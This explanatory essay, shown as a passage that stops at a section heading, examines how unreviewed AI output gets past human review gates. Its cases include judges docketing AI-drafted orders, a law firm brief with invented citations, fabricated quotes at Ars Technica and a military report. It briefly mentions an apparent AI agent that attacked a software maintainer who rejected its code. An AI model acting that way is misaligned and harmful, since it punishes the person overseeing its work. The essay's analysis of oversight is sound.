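# How AI output gets past human review through informal channels

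## What is a review gate, and what counts as going round it?

Many organisations that use AI to write text, code or plans require a person to check the result before anyone relies on it. This requirement can fail even when the checker is competent and willing, because the output reaches its users without going through the checker. For example, an analyst asks a chatbot to write a memo comparing the costs of two suppliers. Company rules require a senior colleague to check AI-written analysis before management uses it. The analyst emails the memo to a manager with the words "just a draft", and the manager copies two figures from it into a budget that goes out the same afternoon. Nobody meant to skip the check, but the senior colleague never saw the memo.

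The senior colleague's check is a *review gate*, a point where someone must check and approve an output before it takes effect. The *formal route* is the path through that gate. The email was an *informal channel*, which is any other path by which an output can reach people or systems that act on it, such as a chat message, pasted text, a shared draft or a personal login. The *point of effect* is the step at which the output changes something in the world. For the memo, that step was sending out the budget, which no longer carried the "draft" label from the email.

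Gates of this kind are older than AI. Under the inspection rules of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, work should not proceed past a "hold point" without the consent of a designated representative. The operator must write down where each hold point is, and nobody may inspect their own work.

*A-SAW* (2026) describes a recent equivalent for AI-written documents, a workflow in which an AI system drafts descriptions of software architecture. Every draft enters as a merge request, a proposed change to a shared repository that someone has to accept. A table in the document names the AI system as author until a human expert has reviewed the text, and the expert's signature then transfers responsibility. The table is a simple form of *provenance*, the record of where an output came from, including which parts AI produced and who checked them. People in two separate roles must also approve the draft,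 and the paper calls this approval the last barrier, one that no draft bypasses. That is plausible for text in the repository, but it can't be true of a paragraph that somebody copies from an open merge request into a chat.

The point of effect depends on the kind of output. A court order takes effect when it goes on the docket, so courts have had to withdraw some AI-drafted orders that were already docketed. Code takes effect when it reaches a live system. An *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text, can reach a point of effect with a single command. For an AI model itself, the point of effect may be *internal deployment*, its use inside the company that built it, often before public release.

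An approval can also come too early. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines an approval as an explicit confirmation, from a user or designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation. It notes that a message may still be in a queue when the recipient's contact details change or the reviewer withdraws consent. Permission for one step also doesn't carry over to the next. Someone allowed to read a document may have no authority to send it on. The manager in the example was free to read the memo, but the gate existed to control whether its figures went into the budget.

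### No gate, a hollow review, or a bypass

Suppose the supplier figures were wrong. People in the company would probably say that "review failed", which could mean three different things. If the company had no rule about AI-written analysis, there was no gate, and the remedy is to create one. If the senior colleague approved the memo after a glance, the failure was a *hollow review*, in which the output passes the gate but the reviewer doesn't check it properly. The example was a *bypass*, in which the output takes effect without passing a gate that should have covered it. A bypass can be deliberate or accidental, and this one was accidental.

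If the company's rule covers "reports", people can disagree about whether a memo is a report, and so about whether an unreviewed memo went round the gate. Some organisations provide an *exception path*, an authorised way to skip or postpone review, for example in an emergency. Using it within its terms is not a bypass. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends that every exception leave a record of who was responsible, the reason, the scope, the evidence available at the time and the follow-up still required. Jarmak warns that without a durable record, the gate becomes optional whenever pressure rises.

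Hollow review, in which someone approves work without properly checking it, can happen even when reviewers aren't lazy. To check a code change properly, a reviewer has to work out what the code should do, read every altered branch and run the tests, while approving it takes one click. Jarmak argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, skimming becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. Overload produces the same result across a whole institution, which still appears to function from outside. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes reviewers who have more submissions than they can examine and keep approving them at the usual pace, some in batches and some because of the applicant's reputation.

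A simulation with American primary-care doctors gives some idea of how much a reviewer can miss. Biro and Ratwani's team gave 20 doctors 18 AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors (*Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*). Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelt medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) for a stomach bug. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

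Doctors reviewing AI-generated drafts missed about two-thirds of the errors. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each of the four faulty drafts got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. In the survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% safe to use.

Not all of this was hollow review in the strict sense. The researchers looked at what the doctors changed, and a doctor can read closely and still overlook an outdated vaccine recommendation. The closest sign of a hollow review is a faulty draft sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors did this, depending on the draft. At least 65% missed each error, so at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft and left the error in.

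The study was also small, artificial, and confined to one hospital system. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use, so the two-thirds figure may not carry over to ordinary practice. But another experiment, reported in *EduPanel* (2026), had a similar result. Experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 55% of those that were off by four points and only 29% of those off by two.

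### Gates that rest on a rule and gates built into the system

The memo's gate was a *policy-enforced gate*, one that works only if people or AI agents follow a rule or instruction. The analyst's email program would send the text whether or not anyone had checked it. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt to wait for approval is also a policy-enforced gate.

An *architecture-enforced gate* is built into the permissions or the software, so that the action fails without a recorded approval. Jarmak runs a website this way. The site's AI agent can only propose changes, in a form that Jarmak can inspect, run, revise or reject, and it has no way to publish a page or write to the live database. A review step in the software is a gate of this type only if a rejection stops the action. Jarmak calls that an effective gate and distinguishes it from an advisory review, where a reviewer can record a rejection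 but the action remains possible.

The idea comes from computer security. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, so it had to guard against malicious users with legitimate accounts. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a mechanism called a *reference monitor*. Whenever a running program tries to reach data, another program or a device, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed to reach it. The monitor must be tamper-proof, must run every time, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can be sure it is correct.

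The condition that it always run addressed a specific weakness. Computers of the time already had a memory protection scheme that kept users' programs away from one another's data. But the operating system needed to reach all of the memory to do its job, so it mostly ran with that protection switched off or set to allow everything. A user who could get the operating system to fetch another user's data could therefore bypass the protection.

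Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the general principle of *complete mediation*, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. This includes access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The paper is also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may have changed since. The queued message with the withdrawn approval is an example of the same problem. The paper's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

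A reference monitor looks up whether a user has permission, whereas a human reviewer has to judge whether the content is right. Anderson's conditions therefore apply to the mechanism that requires an approval, not to the person who gives it. An output that takes effect by another path breaks the condition that the check must always run, and a forged approval breaks the condition against tampering. A hollow review breaks none of the conditions, because the software can work perfectly while the reviewer approves everything. Jarmak concedes that the website's design gives no evidence that a proposed change is correct.

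Engineers now apply the same principle to AI agents. *AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a tool for coding agents that intercepts each request to the operating system before the system carries it out, so that a refused operation never takes effect. A monitor that reacts to events afterwards can't do this. But complete mediation is harder to achieve with agents than it was on a shared mainframe. Zhou and Zhang explain that one action by an agent may set off effects in several tools, in other agents working for it and in outside services, and a check could be missing at any of these. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) cautions that a check outside the model is impossible to bypass only on the path it covers, and the same caution applies to checks in offices.

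### How much a gate catches

Two quantities determine how many faulty outputs a gate stops. *Coverage* is the share of outputs taking effect that went through the gate. The reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of the faulty outputs under review that the reviewer catches. Under simple assumptions the two multiply:

share of faulty outputs caught = coverage × detection rate

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, coverage is 80% and the detection rate is 90%, then 80 of the faulty outputs reach the reviewer, who catches 72 and misses eight. The other 20 go round the gate. So 28 faulty outputs get out, and most of them were never reviewed.

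If the organisation trains its reviewers until they catch 99% of the faulty outputs they see, the share of all faulty outputs caught rises from 72% to about 79%. Better training could never raise it past 80%, because 20 in every 100 faulty outputs still go round the gate. If the organisation instead leaves the reviewers as they are and raises coverage to 95%, the share caught rises to 85.5%.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of coverage, because coverage went up by 15 points and detection by only nine. From the starting position, one more point of coverage adds 0.9 points to the share of faulty outputs caught, and one more point of detection adds 0.8. When reviewers are weak, raising detection helps more. If they catch a third of errors, roughly as the doctors did, 80% coverage stops about 27% of faulty outputs, and perfect coverage would stop only 33%. Doubling the detection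 rate to two-thirds, with coverage still at 80%, would stop 53%. An organisation needs a rough estimate of both rates before it decides which to improve.

The formula also assumes that outputs going round the gate are no more likely to be faulty than the rest, which may well be wrong. Suppose they are twice as likely to be faulty, perhaps because people skip review when they are in a hurry. If 10% of the 800 reviewed outputs and 20% of the other 200 are faulty, there are 80 faulty outputs in the first group and 40 in the second. The reviewer still catches 72, but that is now only 60% of the 120 faulty outputs.

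| Coverage | Detection rate | Caught, if fault rates are equal | Caught, if bypassing outputs are twice as likely to be faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 60% |
| 80% | 99% | 79.2% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 81.4% |

The original 72% can also be too low. If people mostly skip review for trivial things, and outputs that skip it are half as likely to be faulty as reviewed ones, the figure rises to 80%.

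Two further assumptions are that nobody downstream notices a fault the gate let through, and that a reviewer who spots a fault acts on it. The experts in *EduPanel* often didn't act on the faults they spotted. They tended to express less agreement with the AI system's wrong ratings than with its correct ones, yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the system was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right.

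The weakest assumption is probably that the detection rate stays the same when coverage changes, because detection depends on effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in AI-drafted work on company accounts, and could look up a limited number of lines in the original statements. It caught none of the faulty drafts with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. Human reviewers won't follow that curve exactly, but their time is also limited. Raising coverage from 80% to 95% gives them about 19% more to read. If they get no extra time and their detection rate falls from 90% to below 76%, the organisation catches fewer faulty outputs than before.

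## How does unreviewed AI text come to be treated as finished work?

The supplier memo got past review through everyday office habits, and much the same happened in four documented cases from 2025 and 2026. These involved the staff of two American judges, two law firms, a technology news site and a US military command. In each case, text that nobody had properly checked went out, and other people took it for finished work.

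### Two drafts on the docket

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued rulings containing invented material. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both about AI, and they replied in October through the courts' administrative office. Their letters, Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025), give nearly the same explanation, partly in the same words.

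Both judges said the standard practice in their chambers, the small staff of clerks and interns who work for a judge, was to put every draft opinion through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, before entering it on the docket, the court's official record of a case. Neals also banned the use of generative AI for legal research or drafting, but the ban was unwritten, and staff and interns heard about it by word of mouth.

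None of this stopped the errors. A law school intern in Neals's chambers used ChatGPT to research an investors' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, without telling anyone and against the law school's policy. One of Wingate's law clerks used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather public docket information for an order. An early draft of each ruling then went onto the docket without the usual review, Neals's on 30 June and Wingate's on 20 July. Neither judge explained who entered the draft or why that person took it for the final version. The text left the formal route at this step, which is also the one the public knows least about.

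Once the drafts were on the docket, they looked like any other ruling and had legal force. Wingate's order paused a state law that banned diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Both judges later removed the drafts from public view, though the clerks' offices keep copies under their retention rules. The judges didn't want people to cite the drafts, particularly litigants without a lawyer, which suggests that readers could mistake them for final opinions.

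The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the errors, which lawyers in the two cases found. Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the case. The CorMedix opinion attributed inaccurate quotations to the defendants, relied on quotations that don't appear in the decisions it cited, and misreported motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them. The company's lawyers wrote to the court about the errors on 22 July, by which time the draft had stood as a ruling for three weeks. According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, their letter didn't mention AI.

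Wingate replaced his order on 23 July and at first called the mistakes "clerical". Neals withdrew his opinion the same day, and in late August he issued a corrected version that again declined to dismiss the lawsuit. Neals has since put the AI ban in writing and tightened his review procedure. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk now reviews every draft before the judge sees it, and the staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft.

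These remedies only partly address the failure. The intern had already broken two rules against using AI, so putting one of them in writing may not change much. Extra review can't help a draft that never reaches the reviewers, and neither judge described a change to the docketing step. Wingate's printed cases come closest to addressing the problem because a draft that arrives without them is visibly unchecked, but whoever enters it on the docket still has to notice that they are missing.

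Guidance from the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025), sent to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July, recommends that people independently verify everything AI produces and consider disclosing that they used it. It has a similar limit, because someone about to docket the wrong file isn't thinking about verification or disclosure.

The mistake at the docket happened because a draft carries no lasting mark of its status. A document is a draft because of what people have or haven't yet done to it, and the text may not show this. The label is in a file name, a covering email or somebody's memory, and it can be lost when someone renames or uploads the file. Unfinished human writing often has gaps, notes to self and missing references. An AI-assisted draft can have complete sentences and fully formatted citations on the first day, so a person choosing between two files has fewer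 clues about which is finished.

A mark of AI origin that survives in a text helps only if a person or program looks for it before the text takes effect. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of newsroom mistakes, has several examples of marks that didn't prevent publication. In May 2026 The Telegraph published a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in which one paragraph was apparently a chatbot's offer of two more subheadings. In July Bristol Live, a regional news site, published a Facebook post that ended with what looked like a chatbot's offer of alternative headlines. Anyone who read either text to the end could have seen where it came from.

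### What copying does to the origin of a text

When someone pastes text into a new document, the text's history usually isn't copied with it. The record of *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, shows this in unusual detail because the lawyers had to explain under oath how false citations got into their brief. Their statements are attached to a May 2025 order by Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to settle disputes over evidence (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2025).

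A lawyer who presents a brief to a federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments, so in practice somebody has to look up the citations. In one case, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates worked together. K&L Gates barred its lawyers from using an AI tool unless they had trained on it and met other conditions.

On 9 April 2025 Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George who was preparing for a trial the following week, emailed an outline for a brief to two lawyers at K&L Gates. He had done some of the research with Google's Gemini and two AI products made for lawyers, but he didn't mention it. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the brief. He verified the cases he found himself but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Copeland's firm, respected its standards and believed that its sources were "already cite checked".

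The other two lawyers also thought the check was someone else's job. Copeland assumed the people drafting the brief would do it. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, gave high-level comments on the draft and presumed, without asking, that Copeland's firm would check the citations before filing. By the day of filing, the team was circulating several versions, and Copeland later realised nobody had thoroughly checked any of them.

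In the finished brief, the cases Vahedy had looked up and the cases from the outline were in the same format on the same pages, so a reader couldn't tell which were which. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. K&L Gates's block on AI tools had kept both of its lawyers from accessing them, as intended, but it didn't stop the AI text from reaching them by email.

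Wilner caught the problem because the brief had partly persuaded him. He went to read the decisions it relied on and couldn't find one of the cases or a long quotation attributed to another. He emailed the lawyers at about four in the afternoon. By about six they had submitted a new version that removed those two items but still contained around half a dozen other AI errors. Their covering email said the two references had been "inadvertently included" and didn't mention AI. The use of AI came out only after Wilner ordered sworn explanations. The lawyers then checked every citation and had a full list of errors within three days.

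The botched correction shows that errors are also harder to fix when no one knows where the text came from. A reader who finds one bad citation needs to know what else came from the same place. Keech wrote that he had been confident the problem was limited to the items Wilner had found, and that he had attributed it to formatting and submission problems. If the brief had recorded which citations came from the outline, he would have known which others to suspect. Only Copeland knew that AI had helped produce the outline. He sent replacements for the two items but, as far as the sworn statements show, still didn't tell his colleagues about the AI.

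Wilner refused to consider the briefs, denied the plaintiff the documents she had sought and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He called the affair "a collective debacle" and imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer. He wrote that he had nearly put the bogus material into a judicial order. The sanctions are meant to deter other lawyers, but they don't require either firm to change how it checks a brief.

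The same loss can happen within one person's work. On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular plotting software. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an apparent AI agent, which then seems to have published an attack on him. The story attributed quotes to him that he had never said or written. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledges that the site's written policy already prohibited AI-generated material unless it was labelled and presented as a demonstration.

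Benj Edwards, one of the story's two reporters, took responsibility. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that he said he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used a ChatGPT paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog post instead of a direct quotation. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes him as saying he was trying to use an experimental AI tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material".

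In this case quotation marks made the text look finished. Readers assume that words in quotation marks are exactly what the speaker said, and a reporter's colleagues probably do too. The other reporter, Kyle Orland, said that he had always followed the site's rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published". Shambaugh's blog was public, so anyone at the site could have checked the quotations against it in a few minutes, but they had no reason to. Shambaugh himself spotted the false quotations.

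Ars Technica retracted the story, on the same day according to 404 Media and two days later according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. It also dismissed Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed. In April the site announced a public version of its rules in *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026). zdw's summary, *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*, says reporters may not use AI to generate, extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source. That rule would cover what Edwards did, but the older rule already covered it. The announcement describes the standards as Ars Technica's existing ones, now visible to readers.

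Other newsrooms have made the same mistake. Tobitt describes a similar case at The New York Times, which in 2026 attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI summary of his views. According to the paper's correction, published more than two weeks later, the AI tool had presented the summary as a quotation.

A writer can also lose track of where parts of a text came from without copying anything. In one of Tobitt's cases, a freelance critic ran his own draft of a book review through an AI tool, which added language from a Guardian review of the same book. The critic failed to spot the added language. The New York Times published the piece, and one of its readers noticed the similarity.

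### A report in the standard format

The remaining case is much less certain. In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying this happened that spring, during the war with Iran.

The public account relies on unnamed CNN sources. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, four sources described the false report and the preparations to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were getting ready to board. A single source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific didn't respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces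 in the region, didn't immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

It isn't clear what review the report should have had. The Pentagon's principles for AI require systems to be traceable and personnel to exercise appropriate judgement over their use. But CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. Staff may therefore have skipped a required review or done it only superficially, or there may have been no review requirement.

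According to Schuler, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst rewrote this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which circulated within the military. If there was a review between an analyst's working notes and a circulated report, the text either bypassed it or passed through with the error uncorrected.

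The familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered the mistake. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and Schuler mentions no change in procedure since.

It makes some sense for people to trust a report's format. Officers who read many reports can't repeat the work behind each one. Where people normally gather sources, compare them and edit the result before issuing a standard report, the layout is decent evidence that they did this work. AI can produce the same layout in seconds without any of that work. The layout is then much weaker evidence than it used to be, but readers can't notice the change until a report turns out to be wrong.

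A byline can also lead readers to assume that the named reporter checked the story. Tobitt reports that Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter in Ohio, found her name on a Cleveland.com story that had appeared during her honeymoon. Durbin wrote that she "did not write or review a word of it". The site blamed an error and changed the byline to that of a desk that uses AI tools and has staff review the output, so somebody else may well have checked the story.

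It is hard to judge how much the format mattered in the ship case. Nobody has shown that officers would have doubted the same claim in a plain email. A report of nuclear components on a ship near a war zone might have set aircraft moving regardless of its format.

### The "only a draft" exception

Many organisations don't require anyone to check a draft, because reviewers have limited time and shouldn't waste it on sentences the writer may delete. Both judges' chambers worked this way. An early draft could be full of mistakes, because several people would go over it before it reached the docket.

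The exception depends on somebody definitely checking the work later, and in *Lacey* nobody was going to. Copeland called his outline preliminary, and according to his firm's submission to the US District Court for the Central District of California, he had told his colleagues that it was "not intended to be a guide". He understandably believed it was too early to check the outline, and Vahedy understandably believed the time for checking had passed, so neither of them did it.

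Unlike the exception paths that Jarmak recommends, the draft exception usually leaves no record. It also has no clear end. Vahedy used parts of Copeland's outline, other people commented on the result, and somebody filed it, but no one decided that the outline had stopped being a draft.

One way to tighten the exception is to base it on where a text is stored, not on what people call it. A draft could go unchecked while it stayed in a folder from which nobody can publish, file or send anything, but would need review once it left. This would have covered both judges' drafts. It would be harder to apply to Copeland's outline, because colleagues have to send each other drafts to get the work done, and a rule against emailing them wouldn't last long in a busy firm.

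An easier safeguard is to mark each unchecked item as well as the document. If Copeland had typed "not checked" after every citation, the words would probably have gone into the brief with the citations unless someone deleted them on purpose. The Telegraph's stray subheadings suggest that a few such marks would end up in print. That would be embarrassing, but readers can spot a leftover "not checked" far more easily than a made-up case.

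### Were these ordinary human errors?

Both judges blamed people more than software. Neals wrote of "human error", and Wingate of "a lapse in human oversight". Someone who agrees with them could go further and argue that these failures are old, and that AI only made the mistakes strange enough for people to notice. Long before chatbots existed, clerks filed the wrong version of documents, lawyers borrowed citations from colleagues without reading the cases, and reporters confused their own paraphrases with quotations.

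This is mostly right about how the text got out. People can docket the wrong file without AI. Vahedy would have trusted Copeland's outline even if Copeland had written it all by hand, and Copeland couldn't rule out that he had introduced some of the errors himself while copying out his research. Edwards was ill and in a hurry. The ship report is the exception, because AI both made the mistake and wrote up the report, and too little is known to say whether an analyst working alone would have made the same mistake.

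That explanation is less convincing as an account of what the text contained. Filing the wrong draft may be an old mistake, but the draft can now contain worse errors. If the intern in New Jersey had done the research by hand, the early draft might have had weak arguments, wrong page numbers or a misread case. It probably wouldn't have had a string of quotations that appear in none of the decisions cited. A person who researches by hand has to find a case before citing it, so citing one that doesn't exist normally takes a badly garbled reference or a deliberate lie. An honest person using a chatbot can do it by accident.

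A false quotation is easy to expose once someone checks the source, but when it supports a true statement, even an expert reader has little reason to suspect it. In *Lacey* the lawyers argued that their brief had stated the law correctly throughout. Wilner accepted that the inventions "weren't too far off the mark", though he thought this a weak defence. Tobitt describes how Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor, used AI summaries of reports to write a blog about journalism. A journalist at his old paper eventually went through 53 of his posts and found unverifiable quotations in 15 of them. Vandermeersch had already noticed some of these quotations and left them uncorrected.

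AI may also make people check less. Defense One (2026) reports a study by researchers at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results for accuracy. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". This might help to explain the intelligence analyst or Edwards, but not the lawyers at K&L Gates, who were trusting Copeland and had no idea that AI was involved.

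It is not known whether such failures have become more common. Neither judge said how often an unreviewed draft had reached the docket before anyone in chambers used AI. The Administrative Office of the US Courts doesn't nationally track cases in which judges have taken action over AI in lawyers' filings, and knows of them only anecdotally.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because most were discovered by someone with a strong reason to look up the source. The CorMedix lawyers had just lost a motion, Wilner was about to rule on the brief, and Shambaugh knew what he had and hadn't written. Readers of a memo that circulates inside a company rarely have such a strong reason to check.

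## Why do people go round a gate they know about?

Most of the people in the court and newsroom cases didn't mean to skip a check. The intern in Judge Neals's chambers, who broke two sets of rules by using ChatGPT, may be an exception. Long before chatbots existed, researchers were studying *workarounds*, the unofficial methods people use when an official procedure gets in their way. Most of the useful evidence comes from hospitals and corporate computer security.

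### Nurses and the barcode scanner

Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on each medicine and the patient's wristband before giving the medicine. A computer compares the scans with the patient's orders and warns the nurse if something doesn't match. The nurse can then correct the mistake, or override the warning and enter a reason.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied barcode checks on medicines at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed 29 of them along with pharmacists and managers, sat in on staff meetings and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals.

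The team found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses stuck spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, supply cupboards or their own belts, and scanned those. Others scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each one, or muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients. The 31 probable causes were often mundane. Wristbands got soaked or chewed, batteries died, stickers reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode on some medicines, and some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms.

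Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient identity checks. The system allowed most of these overrides and recorded a reason, so they were an exception path rather than a bypass. Scanning a copy of a patient's wristband on the doorjamb was a bypass, but those percentages wouldn't include it, because the computer would record it as a scan of the patient.

In about three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the nurse's stated reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan. Only 35 of the more than 31,000 overrides were attributed to a scanning procedure that was slower or harder than the alternatives. These figures may overstate how often faulty equipment was the cause, because "won't scan" is an easy reason for a hurried nurse to enter. Koppel and colleagues warn that the explanations don't measure how common each cause was.

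The researchers concluded that none of the workarounds was malicious and that poor system design had led to many of them. They thought it should almost always be "easier to follow policy than work around it". The nurses in the study knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. The study also didn't measure harm to patients, so it can't show which workarounds were most dangerous.

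Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who found a smudged label on a medicine and copied and pasted a fresh one from the hospital's ordering system. The scanner could then only compare the order with itself. The nurse probably saw this as fixing a printing problem, and the record would have shown a successful check.

### The limited effort people spend on rules

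For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the benefits and drawbacks of complying for themselves, and on those they perceived for the company. The paper proposes that managers treat people's willingness to comply as a budget that they can overspend.

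According to the slides of *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden people perceive matters more than the burden that could be measured, and it accumulates from one task to the next. An analyst who has already dealt with two expired passwords and a travel form may therefore skip a five-minute review that would have seemed reasonable earlier in the day. Making the review quicker would help, and so would removing other demands, such as the travel form.

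Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this idea, but not to measure anyone's budget. A bigger study by some of the same researchers supports the general point. In *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) analysed interviews with 126 employees and then surveyed 1,256. The main reason people gave for breaking security policies was that the policies conflicted with their work.

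Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, looked more closely at what people do when they break such policies. They analysed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with staff of a multinational company in the US and Britain. All 118 understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. But 47 said following the rules slowed their work down, and 53 had found a security measure blocking it altogether.

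Many of these people invented their own precautions, which the paper calls *shadow security*. One employee copied files onto an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, and deleted them afterwards. Thirteen described staff using colleagues' logins while they waited for their own. One person waited about four months and by then was about to leave. Another employee had learned to ask outsiders to rename blocked files so they would get through the company's filter.

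Managers were often involved in the workarounds. Line managers decided who had access to what and told their teams how to behave, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight employees said that nothing seemed to happen when they reported problems. They probably found it more sensible to solve a problem themselves than to complain again.

The company recruited through a newsletter and took the first people to reply, so the interviewees may have been unusually conscientious. The interviewers also didn't press anyone to admit to breaking rules, so the real number of workarounds was probably higher than reported.

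The equivalent for AI output would be shadow review. If the senior colleague who should check a supplier memo is busy until Thursday, the analyst might ask a friend at the next desk to look it over, or paste it into a second chatbot and ask for mistakes. Either might catch a wrong figure, so the analyst would feel, with some justification, that somebody had checked the memo. But the friend may know nothing about suppliers, and the company would have no record that the senior colleague's review had been skipped.

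### What happens when the reviewer is nearly full

Waiting is one cost of review that is easy to calculate. Suppose one reviewer can check ten items a day on average, and that both the arrival of items and the time each one takes vary at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision, including the review itself, is:

average time in days = 1 / (capacity − arrivals per day)

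| Arrivals per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

The wait grows so sharply because a reviewer can't save up spare time. If nothing arrives on Monday morning, those free hours can't be used for Thursday's rush. As arrivals get closer to capacity, the reviewer has fewer quiet spells to clear a backlog.

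This complicates any attempt to raise coverage. If an office produces ten outputs a day, raising coverage from 80% to 95% sends the reviewer 9.5 items a day instead of eight, and the average wait goes from half a day to two days. Full coverage would send the reviewer ten a day, and the backlog would keep growing.

AI increases the temptation to skip review in two ways. The same staff can produce more drafts, but a person still has to read each one at roughly the old speed. The wait for review also seems longer relative to the time spent writing. When a memo takes two days to write, a half-day review is a fifth of the total time. If a chatbot drafts the memo in ten minutes, the same review accounts for nearly all of it, and skipping it cuts the job from half a day to ten minutes.

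A queue can also hide how much work skips review. Suppose staff submit work only while the average wait is one day or less. A reviewer who can check ten outputs a day can then take nine submissions a day. If the office produces 12 outputs a day, three go round the gate and coverage is 75%. If it produces 18, coverage is 50%. In both cases the manager sees a busy reviewer and a steady one-day turnaround.

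The reviewer can also shorten the queue by reading faster. If 9.5 items arrive a day, reviewing 12 a day instead of ten cuts the average time an item spends at the gate from two days to less than half a day. If the reviewer gets faster by skimming, the result is hollow review. Pressure on the gate can therefore lead to bypassing or hollow review, and an organisation that stops one may get more of the other.

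In real offices, unlike in the model, work often arrives in bursts before a deadline, which tends to lengthen waits, and reviewers can take urgent items first. The model's averages also describe the long run. If the in-tray starts empty, the ten-day wait could take years to build up, so an office might run very close to capacity for some time before anyone noticed a problem.

### When skipping becomes normal

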